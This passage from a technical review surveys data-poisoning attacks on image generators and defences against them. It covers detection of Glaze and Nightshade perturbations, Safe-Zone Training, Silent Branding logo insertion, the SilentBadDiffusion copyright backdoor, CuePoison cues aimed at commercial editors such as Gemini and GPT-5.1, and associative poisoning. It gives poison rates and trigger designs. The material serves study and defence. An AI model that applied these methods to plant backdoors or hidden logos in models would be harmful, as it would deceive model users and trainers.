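Here pₖ is the share of the estimate with value k. A blank estimate has an entropy of zero. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, LightShed flags the picture and subtracts the estimate from it.

Martin and colleagues also describe the perturbations as "low-entropy", which is consistent with flagging high values because the two involve different comparisons. A perturbation is more regular than the painting it sits on, so a network can learn it, but it has more variety than the nearly blank estimate that an untreated picture should produce.

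To see what the detector responds to, the group gave LightShed nine pictures in four versions each: untreated, treated with Glaze, treated with Nightshade, and treated with both. Inside the network, the pictures grouped mainly by content, with smaller differences between treatments. The detector therefore has to pick out a small, regular deviation rather than a separate kind of image. However, nine pictures are a thin basis for general claims.

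### Detection rates

LightShed caught 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged none of the clean ones. The filters in the Nightshade paper caught 47% and wrongly flagged 10% of clean images. An attacker might need roughly 5,600 poisoned pictures to corrupt "fantasy" in a model trained on all of LAION-Aesthetic, and at LightShed's detection rate about one of them would go undetected.

A detector that flags none of n clean test images could still have a false-positive rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. With 10,000 test images, that would allow a rate of 0.03%, or 180,000 wrongly flagged pictures in a collection of 600 million, which a trainer could easily do without.

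Foerster and colleagues also report that a single LightShed model can recognise images perturbed by different tools. This is plausible, since the tools work in similar ways. Detection is harder when nobody outside a tool's developers has been able to run it. There are then no pairs of clean and perturbed images to train on, so detection depends on the new perturbation resembling the old ones. Toolmakers could try to evade detection by making their perturbations far more random, but according to Fast Company Middle East this might make the picture unrecognisable to people.

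The LightShed researchers say they did not intend a real attack on the tools or on artists, and in a University of Cambridge statement Foerster called for "more resilient, artist-centred protection strategies". The team told the toolmakers about the weaknesses and shares its code only on request, for research. Restricting the code keeps it away from casual users but does little to stop a well-funded company from building its own version from the published description.

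### Cleaning a picture can damage it

Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed also removes the perturbations effectively, but a later test was less favourable. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need…*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested a version of LightShed that its developers had trained for Mist, another tool meant to prevent imitation. They used it to clean treated pictures of cats, trained a generator on groups of five cleaned pictures, and asked people to compare its output with that of a generator trained on untreated pictures. Participants preferred the output from untreated pictures in more than 85% of pairs. The two papers share an author, Murtuza Jadliwala, so the later result did not come from an entirely separate group.

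Pleimling and colleagues conclude that LightShed fails to remove Mist's protection, but they found no significant difference between output from untreated pictures and output from uncleaned Mist-treated pictures. Taken at face value, these results mean the cleaning did more harm than Mist did. The study may also have been too small to detect Mist's effect, with 15 participants and 100 pairs divided among five conditions. Either way, a trainer can't assume that subtracting an estimated perturbation restores the original picture.

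General-purpose image-to-image models, which redraw a picture according to a short written instruction, did better. After OpenAI's GPT-4o had processed the Mist-treated cats, participants judged the generator's output more fitting than its output from untreated cats in over 80% of pairs. This suggests that GPT-4o improved the pictures as well as removing the perturbation. Such redrawing helps someone who wants good pictures of cats, but it might remove the brushwork that someone copying a painter wants to keep.

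Pleimling and colleagues tested art styles separately. With their method, the correct style was among a classifier's top three guesses for 74.6% of generated images, compared with 48.2% for INSIGHT, an earlier method designed to remove such protections. Some style clearly survives the redrawing, although an automated classifier may miss differences that matter to an artist.

### Which noise levels carry the poison

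Safe-Zone Training leaves the trainer with less to restore. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, by Styborski, Lyu and colleagues, presents it as a defence for textual inversion, a method that teaches a generator a new concept from about five pictures. Textual inversion keeps the generator's weights fixed and adjusts only the list of numbers that represents one invented word, until prompts containing that word produce the new concept.

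The training uses the noise-prediction loss described earlier. The group asked at which noise steps, t, a perturbation can affect the word's learned meaning.

At t = 0, the mixture of image and noise is all image, so the network has no information about which noise to predict. Its best guess is zero for any picture or word. The loss is high, but changing the word can't reduce it. At t = 1,000, the mixture is pure noise, which the network can copy, so the loss is close to zero for any word. The word can only affect the loss at the steps in between. Measurements of the gradient, which shows how much small changes to the word would change the loss, indicate that most of the learning happens in the lower and middle steps.

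Many attacks perturb a picture to raise this loss, averaged over the same steps, so the perturbation concentrates at the steps where the loss responds most, roughly those below 600. To check this, the group applied the ADM+ attack to 1,000 LAION images and measured the loss at 21 steps. The attack raised the loss at lower and middle steps but left it unchanged at t = 0 and at high steps. A trainer who uses only the high steps should therefore avoid most of the poison and still be able to learn from the picture's broad shapes, which remain visible.

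### The three parts of Safe-Zone Training

Safe-Zone Training combines this restriction with JPEG compression and a mask.

These attacks limit how far each pixel may change and gain most by using the full allowance, so the changes cluster at the largest permitted increase and decrease. JPEG compression spreads them into a bell-shaped distribution resembling ordinary random error, so the picture still differs from the original, but no longer in the way the attacker calculated.

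The mask makes training ignore errors outside the object that the pictures have in common. A separate segmentation model outlines the object. The perturbation covers the whole picture because the attack's limit restricts how much each pixel can change, not how many pixels can change. Training on clean pictures reduces the loss mainly inside the object, but training on poisoned ones reduced it by the same proportion inside and outside, which means the word being learned was also absorbing irrelevant background.

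Styborski and colleagues tested each part against six attacks. They used DINOv2, a trained image network, to score how closely the generated images resembled the clean training pictures (higher is better). The table shows the average score over all six attacks and the scores for two of them, ADM+ and EA. ADM+ raises the noise-prediction loss, while EA makes the picture's compressed features resemble those of an unrelated image.

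| Training method | Clean pictures | ADM+ | EA | Average of six attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| JPEG only | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| High noise levels only | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Mask only | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| JPEG and high noise levels | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| JPEG and mask | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| All three | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

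The full method makes training on poisoned images work as well as ordinary training on clean ones. Most of the improvement comes from JPEG compression and the mask. Training only at high noise levels, the part that follows from the paper's main finding, hardly changes the average by itself. It helps considerably against ADM+ but worsens results for the three weakest attacks. It does almost nothing against EA, which makes sense because EA changes the compressed features directly and doesn't involve noise levels.

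The restriction is more useful after compression, where it raises the average from 0.37 to 0.43 without a segmentation model. Adding it to JPEG and the mask raises the average by only 0.01, and that comparison isn't exact because the full method also uses a slightly lower noise cutoff and a wider mask.

In the same experiment, the purification method PDMPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean each picture before training, averaged 0.24 on poisoned pictures and only 0.25 on clean ones. It therefore seems to erase the object's details whether or not the pictures are poisoned.

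These results don't show that Safe-Zone Training would stop Nightshade. EA resembles Nightshade most closely because both pull features towards an unrelated image. But Nightshade targets the training of the generator itself, whereas these experiments kept the generator fixed. The mask also requires an object with an outline, which an artist's style doesn't have.

### Simple processing against style protection

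Glaze is meant to stop people from fine-tuning a generator on an artist's pictures to imitate their style. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested whether Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth (first made to prevent fake pictures of real people) could stop an imitator who makes a modest effort. They did not test Nightshade.

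The group applied various kinds of simple processing to 18 treated pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the results. Five people compared each generated image with one from a generator trained on the artist's untreated work. They would prefer the image from treated work half the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

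The most effective method, noisy upscaling, adds random noise to the picture and then redraws it with an upscaling model. Its median score was above 40% for all three tools, so it removed most of the protection. Its components were available before the tools came out. Picking the best of four methods for each image beat the unprotected baseline, but that comparison gave the imitator four attempts per image and the baseline only one.

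Glaze protected art less well than its original evaluation had implied, even when nobody tried to defeat it. When a model was fine-tuned on treated art using a standard script slightly different from the developers' own, people preferred the resulting image 30% of the time, compared with the at most 10% implied by the original evaluation. This may be the more worrying result for artists, who can't control an imitator's software or check how well their own style is protected.

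In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, the Glaze team (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) argued that IMPRESS, an earlier purification method, had limited effect except on the work of well-known historical artists, which generators have already learned. Hönig and colleagues checked whether this was also true of noisy upscaling and found almost the same scores for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%). However, their judges were online workers, and artists might notice differences that other people miss. Most of the artists they approached were reluctant to take part in a study exposing the tools' limits.

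In its reply to Hönig and colleagues, the Glaze team confirmed that noisy upscaling significantly affected version 1 of the tool and had some effect on version 2.0. It objected that the method replaces much of the original picture with a model's predictions, destroying the detail that an imitator wants to learn. Faces, textured work and high-contrast work are damaged most, while smooth, flat-coloured art is more vulnerable to imitation. After receiving the researchers' code, the team acknowledged that it produced better images than the version the team had first tested.

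The two groups agree on much of the evidence but disagree about whether imperfect protection is worth offering. Hönig and colleagues worry that it gives artists false confidence and leads them to publish work they would otherwise have withheld. The Glaze team answers that antivirus programs and spam filters are also imperfect but still useful, and that artists understand the contest is ongoing.

Glaze is like antivirus software in that even a weak obstacle discourages some imitators. But an antivirus update protects everything on the computer from then on, while a new version of Glaze does nothing for copies of a picture that other people have already saved. Glaze therefore makes the most sense for artists who would have published their work anyway, since they gain some protection and lose only a little image quality.

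### Who gets the last move

An artist has to choose a perturbation before publishing a picture, but a trainer can save the picture and wait for a better detector. The Glaze team suggests treating pictures again with newer versions, but as Hönig and colleagues point out, the older copy may survive in a web archive. The team released version 2.1 to resist noisy upscaling, but work treated with earlier versions remains exposed to it. By November 2026 the latest version was 2.2, and the only change announced on the Glaze website was support for newer graphics cards.

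The last step is valuable because JPEG compression fully protected image captioners until Wu and colleagues adapted their attack to it, after which it hardly helped.

That is a concern for Safe-Zone Training, because JPEG compression is its most effective single part. The main comparison uses attacks from earlier work, none of them redesigned to defeat the method. The restriction to high noise levels might be harder to defeat. If the loss barely responds at those levels, an attacker can have little effect there, so the restriction could be the most important part against a prepared attacker, even though it adds the least in the table. This would need testing.

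Redrawing the whole picture seems to withstand adaptive attacks better than compressing it. Pleimling and colleagues rebuilt two protection schemes with their redrawing model inside the program that computes the perturbation. For UnGANable, which protects faces from manipulation, only about three of 17 pictures stayed protected. For SIREN, which marks pictures so that owners can tell whether a model has trained on them, redrawing still cut the detection rate from 99% to zero. These tests were small and did not include Glaze or Nightshade, but the results agree with the captioning experiments, in which DiffPure, another redrawing method, stopped nearly all of the adaptive attack.

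DiffPure is slow, however. At the speed measured in those experiments, one graphics card would need about 850 years to clean LAION-Aesthetic's 600 million images. A large company could spread the work over thousands of cards, but running a fast detector on every image and cleaning only those it flags would take less computation. RemedyGS, a defence for 3D reconstruction, also combines a detector with a purifier.

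With that arrangement, a perturbation that escapes the detector also escapes the cleaning. Artists who use a public tool can't easily exploit this, because the trainer can run the same tool and retrain the detector. A saboteur who writes a private program can exploit it more easily, because the trainer has no examples of the program's output, while the saboteur can test pictures against any public detector and publish only those that pass. The perturbation only has to stay hidden until someone trains on it. A better detector could later find the pictures in the stored dataset, but the trainer would still have to retrain the model or return to an earlier version.

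## Silent Branding: poisoned images with no visible flaw and no trigger

Nightshade and the captioning attacks hide a calculated pattern in the pixels, and a trainer who can remove the pattern can use the picture. Silent Branding instead puts an actual logo into the scene where it looks natural, such as on a backpack. A generator fine-tuned on enough of these pictures starts adding the logo to images even when the prompt doesn't mention it. *Silent Branding Attack*, by researchers at KAIST in South Korea and the company DeepAuto.ai, describes a scenario in which a business seeking free advertising uploads an attractive dataset to a sharing site, hobbyists train on it, and the logo spreads with the pictures they post. An attacker could use the same method to spread a hate symbol.

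### A pattern that no caption explains

People who fine-tune generators already knew that if every training photograph of a dog shows the same sofa, the model tends to draw the sofa too, which they considered a nuisance. To isolate this effect, the researchers fine-tuned SDXL on pictures of one toy in many places and styles, with captions that didn't mention the toy. When they then prompted the model for "a cozy campfire scene" and other things unrelated to the toy, the toy appeared in every image they show.

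The noise-prediction loss explains why. If the captions never mention the toy, the network cannot use them to distinguish pictures that contain it from pictures that don't, so it reduces its error by predicting the toy regardless of the caption. By this reasoning, a model that had learned its training set perfectly would draw a logo about as often as the logo appears in that set.

### Blending the logo in

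The attack's software first fine-tunes a generator to draw the chosen logo. It then uses that generator to edit each picture slightly, over and over, until the logo appears somewhere. Because the edits barely change the layout, the logo tends to appear where one would plausibly fit. Finally, the software redraws only that spot in the original picture with the logo, in the picture's own style, and leaves the caption unchanged.

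The changes average 0.095 on LPIPS in one dataset and 0.102 in the other, above Nightshade's limit of 0.07. People overlook the logo because it seems to belong in the scene, and the usual filters miss it for the same reason. Pixel-noise filters detect calculated textures, which the logo doesn't have. JPEG compression should leave the logo in place just as it leaves the backpack. A caption check still matches a picture of a backpack to the word "backpack", so the average matching score changes by only 0.008. The attacker can also start with pictures that score well.

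In a test of concealment, participants looked at 25 poisoned images, all with the same logo, and 25 originals, and said which were suitable for training and which looked manipulated. They rejected between 0.5% and 1.5% of the images in each group, although they easily spotted logos pasted in at random. OpenAI's GPT-4o did the same task and rejected slightly more of the poisoned images than people did, but not many more poisoned images than originals. The participants and GPT-4o judged the images for signs of tampering, so the test doesn't show whether people would notice the repeated logo if asked to look for repetition.

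### How often the logo appears

The researchers fine-tuned SDXL in two settings. In one, the user trains it on high-quality Midjourney images so that it follows prompts better. In the other, the user trains it to copy the style of an old tarot deck. Each poisoned model then generated 100 images from varied prompts, and a detector counted those with the logo. The table gives the share of images with the logo and, in brackets, the first epoch (pass through the training data) at which the logo appeared in any of four test images. The trigger-free figures are averages over eight invented logos.

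| Poison rate | Midjourney, no trigger | Tarot, no trigger | Midjourney, trigger "4K, high quality" | Midjourney, trigger "backpack" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | not given | not given | 6.5% (14.5) | 8.5% (12) |
| 5% | not given | not given | 45.5% (9.5) | 48.5% (6) |
| 10% | not given | not given | 51.5% (7.5) | 61.0% (5) |
| 25% | 10.5% (28) | 14.3% (82) | 65.0% (5) | 78.5% (3.5) |
| 50% | 25.6% (19.5) | 21.3% (42.5) | not given | not given |
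| 100% | 45.0% (10) | 39.7% (28) | not given | not given |

Without a trigger, the logo appears in the output roughly half as often as in the training data. Part of the shortfall may come from the detector, which can miss heavily stylised logos. If the same proportion held at lower rates, poisoning 1% of the images would put the logo in about one output in 200. The attack therefore suits a small dataset that the attacker assembles and uploads, because they can easily poison every image in it. It is poorly suited to web-scale collections, where an attacker using expired domains can control only a fraction of 1% of the images.

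The two right-hand columns show how much more poisoned data the attack needs without a trigger. In these tests, the researchers either added the common phrase "4K, high quality" to the captions of the poisoned images or put the logo only on pictures of backpacks. Poisoning 5% of the data then worked about as well as poisoning all of it without a trigger. This is probably because few clean examples of the phrase or object remain to counteract the poison, much as in Nightshade's attack on a single concept. The logo is then tied to certain prompts, as in the triggered backdoors covered later, but so many users type "4K, high quality" that this hardly limits the attack.

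The poisoned models otherwise performed almost as well as models trained on clean data. Their score for matching images to prompts was 0.313 instead of 0.314, and their similarity to the tarot style was 0.872 instead of 0.880. The attack also worked on other generators. When every Midjourney image was poisoned, the logo appeared in 28% of images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 24% from FLUX.

The logo can also pass from one model to the next. The researchers trained new models on images generated by poisoned ones. In one trial, the poisoned model drew the logo in 51% of its images, and the new model drew it in 43%. In the weakest of the four trials, the share fell from 18% to 7%.

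The model learns a logo faster when more of the training images contain it. On the Midjourney images, raising the poison rate from 25% to 100% brought the logo's first appearance forward from epoch 28 to epoch 10, but it also gave a defender four times as many copies to find. Logo size probably involves a similar trade-off. A logo is harder to notice if it is smaller or placed where people seldom look, but a small logo gives the model less to learn from. In a related test by Sun and colleagues, in which a second model had to pick up a hidden logo, smaller logos generally worked less often. Smooth surfaces such as snowfields also limit the attack, because the software either makes the logo too obvious or fails to insert it.

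### A copyrighted picture in pieces

An attacker can also hide a whole picture by dividing it among many others. *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a copyright owner who wants to sue the company behind a generator for reproducing their picture. Companies try to prevent such claims by keeping copyrighted pictures out of their training data. The attack, SilentBadDiffusion, is meant to get around this precaution.

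Software splits the picture into about five elements and gives each a short description, such as "blue body" or "finned ears" for a cartoon creature. An image generator then creates new scenes around each element, and each scene gets an accurate caption that includes the element's description. The software redoes any scene that a copy detector finds too close to the original. After training on these scenes, the model can reassemble the picture when a prompt lists all the descriptions. That prompt is the trigger, though it reads like any other detailed request.

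Wang and colleagues counted an output as infringing if the copy detector scored its similarity to the original above 0.5. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Pokémon pictures, with one picture held out as the target. The trigger prompt produced infringing images 9% of the time at a poison rate of 5%, 33% at 10%, and 37% at 15%. When the target was a Midjourney picture and the clean data came from LAION, the figures were 17%, 48% and 55%.

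In a harder test, they kept the number of poisoned images at about 118 and added more clean ones.

| Clean images | Poison rate | Infringing outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 2.34% | 25.2% |
| 10,000 | 1.19% | 15.7% |
| 30,000 | 0.40% | 4.6% |
| 60,000 | 0.20% | 1.1% |

Even the success rate in the last row might be enough for someone preparing a lawsuit, who can run the prompt a hundred times and keep the best result. But as the number of clean images grows from 10,000 to 60,000, the success rate falls to a fourteenth, while the poison rate falls only to a sixth. The same 118 poisoned images would be unlikely to have any effect in a collection of hundreds of millions. A fixed number of poisoned examples is enough for rare trigger phrases in language models but not here, perhaps because ordinary descriptions such as "blue body" also occur in clean captions.

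The title's claim that stronger models are easier to poison is based on five versions of Stable Diffusion. The infringement rate on Pokémon pictures rose from 9% in version 1.1 to 33% in version 1.4, then dipped to 31% in version 1.5. Wang and colleagues argue that better models are better at combining several described elements, which the attack requires. That is plausible, but the five versions share one design and differ mainly in how long they were trained, so the results don't show that every kind of poisoning gets easier as models improve.

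The poisoned scenes narrowly pass the copy detector. On the Pokémon data, the scene closest to the target scored 0.44 on average, compared with 0.49 for the closest clean picture. That scene ranked about 18th in the dataset for similarity to the target. A defender who already suspected which picture the attacker was targeting could rank the dataset by similarity to it and inspect a short list.

### Faint cues that an editor amplifies

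CuePoison, the attack by Sun and colleagues, uses a logo too faint for most people to see and relies on a second model to bring it out. Many people generate a picture with one model and edit it with another. The editing model takes both the picture and a written instruction as input, so if someone asks it to add a car to a picture containing a nearly invisible Mercedes star, it may add a Mercedes.

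The effect depends on the request and the background. With a star that differed from its surroundings by only two brightness levels, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash drew the logo in 45% of edits that asked for a car but only 3% of those that asked for a laptop. On textured backgrounds, the rate for cars fell to 1%. CuePoison therefore works best on the plain surfaces that cause trouble for Silent Branding.

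The attacker also needs a different kind of access. In Silent Branding, the attacker supplies a dataset and the victim trains on it. In CuePoison, the attacker fine-tunes FLUX.1-dev to draw the cues and releases the finished weights. Training starts with clearly visible cues and gradually fades them, since faint cues alone provide little training signal.

Sun and colleagues tested six cues: the Apple, Mercedes-Benz and McDonald's logos, and the outlines of an Eastern dragon, a tornado and Mount Fuji. They used two commercial editors, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1, and chose only instructions related to the cue. Thirty volunteers judged whether they could see the cue before editing and the attacker's chosen object afterwards.

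The poisoned generators included the cue in 84% of images. When the cue was present, Gemini drew the chosen object 61% of the time and GPT 53%, averaged over judgments by the volunteers and an automated judge. Together, these figures give an overall success rate of 48% of all generated images.

That rate includes cues that people noticed before editing and objects that the editor would have drawn anyway. According to the volunteers, the cue went unnoticed and then took effect in 40% of Gemini's edits and 20% of GPT's. Including images in which the generator failed to plant a cue, the rates are about a third of generated images for Gemini and a sixth for GPT. These rates are still high for an attack on a commercial editor that the attacker never touches, but they apply only when the user happens to ask for something related.

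The researchers report that the cues can survive resizing, screenshots and re-encoding, but their figures suggest that such processing still helps the defender a good deal. When they added cues directly to finished pictures, the volunteers' judgments showed an average gain of 49 percentage points over unaltered pictures with Gemini. After processing, the gain fell to 17 points.

They also retrained a generator with Silent Branding's method for comparison. The method rarely planted a cue, and people could see every one it did plant. The comparison was hardly fair, because Silent Branding is meant to make its logos visible in the output.

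### Detectors and audits

A logo detector looks only for logos chosen in advance. *CIDER* (Shen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) trained its detector on a fixed public collection of logos. *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING* (Malarz, Manjak and colleagues, 2025) used a vision-language model to choose among 12 brands and "no brand". Either method could easily miss the logo of a new company, and new companies may have the most to gain from free exposure. The Silent Branding experiments used eight invented logos and six real ones that SDXL could not already draw.

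Poisoned images are much easier to find if the trainer has a picture of the logo. The Silent Branding software includes a detector that finds anything resembling a logo and compares it with a reference image, and a trainer could run the same check on a suspicious dataset. But a trainer is unlikely to have a reference image until somebody has noticed the problem.

People who download a model's finished weights can audit its output without the training data, by generating images from ordinary prompts and looking for a logo that keeps appearing. If a poisoned model draws the logo in 10.5% of its images, as SDXL did at a poison rate of 25%, a batch of 50 will contain at least one example 99.6% of the time. The auditor still has to recognise that an unfamiliar logo doesn't belong there.

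For well-known brands, the auditor also needs a baseline from an unpoisoned model, because these models add logos too. Shen and colleagues gave four leading generators prompts that named no brand but described scenes where one might appear, such as a person working on a laptop in a coffee shop. They scored each image for brand neutrality, on a scale where an image with no brand gets 100% and one with a single unmistakable brand gets 47%. The four models averaged between 30% and 32%. Adding an instruction such as "no logo" raised FLUX.1's average by only two points.

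Branding is also becoming more common in the output of unpoisoned models. On the benchmark by Malarz and colleagues, which includes prompts that name a brand, the average brand score rose from 0.49 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 0.73 for FLUX.1-dev. An Apple logo on a generated laptop is therefore weak evidence of poisoning. A better test is to run the same prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and look for logos that have become more common.

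Audits with ordinary prompts are unlikely to find SilentBadDiffusion, because a prompt would have to list the right elements together. Such audits could find CuePoison if the auditor also asks an editor to make a range of changes to the images. Increasing the contrast of plain areas might expose the cues with less work, but Sun and colleagues did not test any detector.

### Searching a dataset for repeated content

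A defender who doesn't know the logo can still search for repetition by comparing many images from the training set, or from a large sample of it. *Silent Branding Attack* proposes this as the most suitable defence. When the researchers showed GPT-4o several images at once and asked about the set, it could pick out the repeated pattern. Once it had found the logo in one image, it consistently found it in later ones. Running such a large model over a whole dataset is expensive, and the researchers left a more efficient method for future work.

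How well random inspection works depends heavily on the poison rate. If a defender examines ten images drawn at random, the chance that at least two contain the logo is 76% at a poison rate of 25% but only 0.4% at 1%. A trigger-free attack at the rates tested is therefore fairly easy to detect this way. The version with a trigger can use far fewer poisoned images, so a defender would do better to group images by caption first and compare, for example, all the backpacks.

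A search that takes less computation might use a general detector to crop every logo-like region and then group similar crops. Searching for duplicates of whole images would not work, because only a small part of each image repeats. The defender also has to know what normally repeats in this kind of data, since cards from one tarot deck share a layout and web photographs often contain genuine logos.

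The same approach could work against SilentBadDiffusion, which uses each element of the copyrighted picture in about 24 scenes. It would not help against associative poisoning, which changes which features occur together without making any of them more common.

Better captions might weaken Silent Branding without any search for poisoned images. The model learns to draw the logo unprompted because the captions don't mention it. If a trainer's captioning software wrote "a backpack with a red bird emblem", the model could tie the emblem to those words instead. The software would have to detect small logos and mention them consistently, and the idea would need testing.

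### Tracing a copied picture back to its source

*CopyrightShield* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts from an infringing image and estimates how strongly each training image pushed the model's weights towards that output, looking only at the region that contains the copied element. It then flags the most influential training images. The defender needs the training set, the trigger prompt and an infringing output. That is a lot to know in advance, but a copyright owner who sues would have to show the output and might well have to disclose the prompt.

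In tests against SilentBadDiffusion, the method caught 54% to 60% of the poisoned images, and 69% to 89% of the images it flagged were poisoned. Removing about half of the poisoned images weakens the attack but does not stop it. When Wang and colleagues mixed only half of their 118 poisoned images with 10,000 clean ones, the infringement rate fell from 16% to 7%.

Guo and colleagues therefore also retrain the model with a penalty for reproducing the flagged images. Detection and retraining together cut the infringement rate by an average of 57%. On Pokémon pictures at a 10% poison rate, the rate fell from 65% to 31%, so the attacker's prompt would still work almost one time in three.

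## Associative poisoning: changing correlations while every feature keeps its frequency

A defender can look for Silent Branding by searching for something that appears too often. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, describe an attack that changes which features occur together without making any of them more common. After the attack, a set of portraits has as many open mouths and as many people wearing lipstick as before, but the generator learns to associate the two. The attacker has to alter part of the training data but needs no trigger and no control over the training process.

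The attack is most likely to harm people who use generators to make synthetic datasets, such as medical images that stand in for private patient records. If the generator has learned a false link between a diagnosis and the patient's sex, a classifier trained on its images could learn the link too. Mohus and colleagues give this as an example but did not train such a classifier.

### Moving images between four groups

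Suppose each of two features occurs in half of the training images, and neither tells you anything about the other.

| Share of images | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both features | 25% | 40% |
| First feature only | 25% | 10% |
| Second feature only | 25% | 10% |
| Neither feature | 25% | 40% |
| Total with the first feature | 50% | 50% |
| Total with the second feature | 50% | 50% |
| Correlation | 0 | 0.6 |

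In a set of 1,000 images, the attacker replaces 150 that have only the first feature with 150 that have both. This adds 150 examples of the second feature. To cancel the increase, the attacker replaces 150 images that have only the second feature with 150 that have neither. Every replacement can be a genuine photograph, with no perturbation or false caption to detect.

In general, let a, b, c and d be the shares of images with neither feature, only the second, only the first, and both. The attack picks a number ε and changes the shares as follows:

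(a, b, c, d) → (a + ε, b − ε, c − ε, d + ε)

A positive ε links the features and a negative one drives them apart. The only limit is that no share can fall below zero. If the features occur in shares p and q of the images, the new correlation is

correlation = (ad − bc + ε) / √(p(1 − p)·q(1 − q))

In the example, ad − bc is 0, ε is 0.15 and the square root is 0.25, which gives a correlation of 0.6. The correlation changes linearly with ε, so an attacker can also remove a real correlation entirely by choosing ε = bc − ad.

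The poison rate is twice ε, so the example requires replacing 30% of the dataset. Replacing 1% of the images in that example would change the correlation by only 0.02. Correlating rare features takes fewer poisoned images, and Nightshade also relies on rarity. If two unrelated features each occur in 1% of images, replacing 1% of the dataset raises their correlation to about 0.5.

Keeping the totals fixed weakens the attack only slightly. Replacing 25% of the images in the balanced way gives a correlation of 0.5. An attacker who ignored the totals could use the same 25% to turn every "first only" image into a "both" image. That would give a correlation of 0.58, but the second feature's share would rise from 50% to 75%, which anyone counting it would notice.

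### What the proofs cover

The proof of stealth shows that poisoning leaves each feature's frequency unchanged. The share of images with the first feature is c + d before poisoning and (c − ε) + (d + ε) after, which equals c + d. The same calculation applies to the second feature.

The feasibility proof uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one feature helps predict the other and is zero only when they are independent. Mohus and colleagues show that if two yes-or-no features start out independent, mutual information rises as ε moves away from zero in either direction. Its slope is the logarithm of (a + ε)(d + ε) / ((b − ε)(c − ε)). That ratio is 1 when ε is zero, above 1 when ε is positive, and below 1 when ε is negative. If the features start out negatively correlated, increasing ε from zero first lowers mutual information to zero and then raises it.

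Both proofs are about the training data. They don't show that a generator will copy the altered correlation, which is an assumption that only experiments can test. The stealth proof also covers only the two chosen features. Swapping whole photographs can change how often a third feature appears, unless the attacker matches the replacements on that feature too. The paper gives a procedure for this but doesn't test it, because the supply of matching photographs shrinks with every feature added.

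For continuous features, such as the average redness of an image, the attacker swaps values between images. A suitable swap always raises the correlation, but no rule based only on the two images involved can guarantee that mutual information also rises, because that depends on the rest of the dataset.

### What the generators learned

Mohus and colleagues tested two generators that take no written prompt. DDPM-IP is a diffusion model, and Diffusion StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. The training images, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, came from CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 labelled features, and Recipe1M, a set of food pictures with recipes. They trained ten clean and ten poisoned models for each combination and used classifiers to label the features in the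 generated images. DDPM-IP did not train stably on the food pictures.

| Feature pair | Generator | Correlation, clean | Correlation, poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open mouth and lipstick | Diffusion StyleGAN | 0.131 | 0.483 |
| Open mouth and lipstick | DDPM-IP | 0.018 | 0.201 |
| High cheekbones and male | Diffusion StyleGAN | −0.135 | 0.440 |
| High cheekbones and male | DDPM-IP | −0.063 | 0.161 |
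| Vanilla extract and baking soda | Diffusion StyleGAN | 0.000 | 0.275 |
| Olive oil and eggs | Diffusion StyleGAN | −0.143 | −0.117 |

All six changes are statistically significant and in the intended direction. The last is tiny, and it is the only yes-or-no case in which the attack weakened an existing correlation without reversing it. The paper says the attack can "forge and erase" dependencies, but the evidence for forging is much stronger than the evidence for erasing.

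The colour experiments did try to weaken strong correlations, but their results were mixed. With Diffusion StyleGAN, only one of six attacks on pairs of average colours had a significant effect. With DDPM-IP, both attempts to weaken a correlation worked, but an attempt to strengthen the correlation between green and blue weakened it instead.

The poison rates are high. For cheekbones and sex, Mohus and colleagues work through the largest possible attack, which replaces 70,170 images, or 58% of the training set. By the formula above, this raises the correlation in the training data from about −0.25 to 0.94. The poisoned generators showed much weaker correlations than their training data, but so did the clean ones. The clean Diffusion StyleGAN models reproduced only about half of the original −0.25, and the clean DDPM-IP models about a quarter. Part of the loss may come from the classifiers'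 labelling mistakes, which make any correlation look weaker.

In a separate test on open mouths and lipstick, the group varied the share of the dataset the attacker controlled. The effect was not significant at 5%, but it was significant from 10% upwards and kept growing up to 30%, the highest share tested. These rates are realistic for someone who contributes heavily to a small crowdsourced dataset or publishes their own. For common features, they are far higher than an attacker could reach through expired domains in a web-scale collection.

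The attack is also limited by the supply of replacement photographs. Mohus and colleagues drew them from a held-out fifth of each dataset. In CelebA, that fifth contains only about 5,300 men with high cheekbones, whereas the 58% attack needs 35,085. The attack would have to use each photograph six or seven times, which a simple search for duplicates would expose. Without repeats, there are only enough photographs to replace about 9% of the training set. The group suggests that deepfake-style editing could overcome this limit, though it might leave artefacts.

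None of these experiments used a text-to-image model. In such a model, a planted correlation would probably matter most when the prompt specifies neither feature, as in "a portrait of a person", and less when it specifies both.

### Hidden from whom?

Mohus and colleagues grade the stealth of an attack by the information about the clean data that a simple detector would need to catch it. The total number of images is enough to reveal added images, and the frequency of each feature is enough to reveal a change in how common a feature is. Detecting associative poisoning requires data on how often each pair of features occurs together.

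The paper counts an attack as stealthy if the poisoned models show no significant difference in feature frequencies or in FID. For the yes-or-no features, the frequencies did not differ significantly, but this is weak evidence of stealth because they varied so widely among models that a moderate effect of the attack could easily go undetected. High cheekbones, for example, occur in 45% of the training images. Among the 20 clean and poisoned Diffusion StyleGAN models for the pair that includes this feature, its share in the output ranged from 6% to 51%, and half of the models were below 20%.

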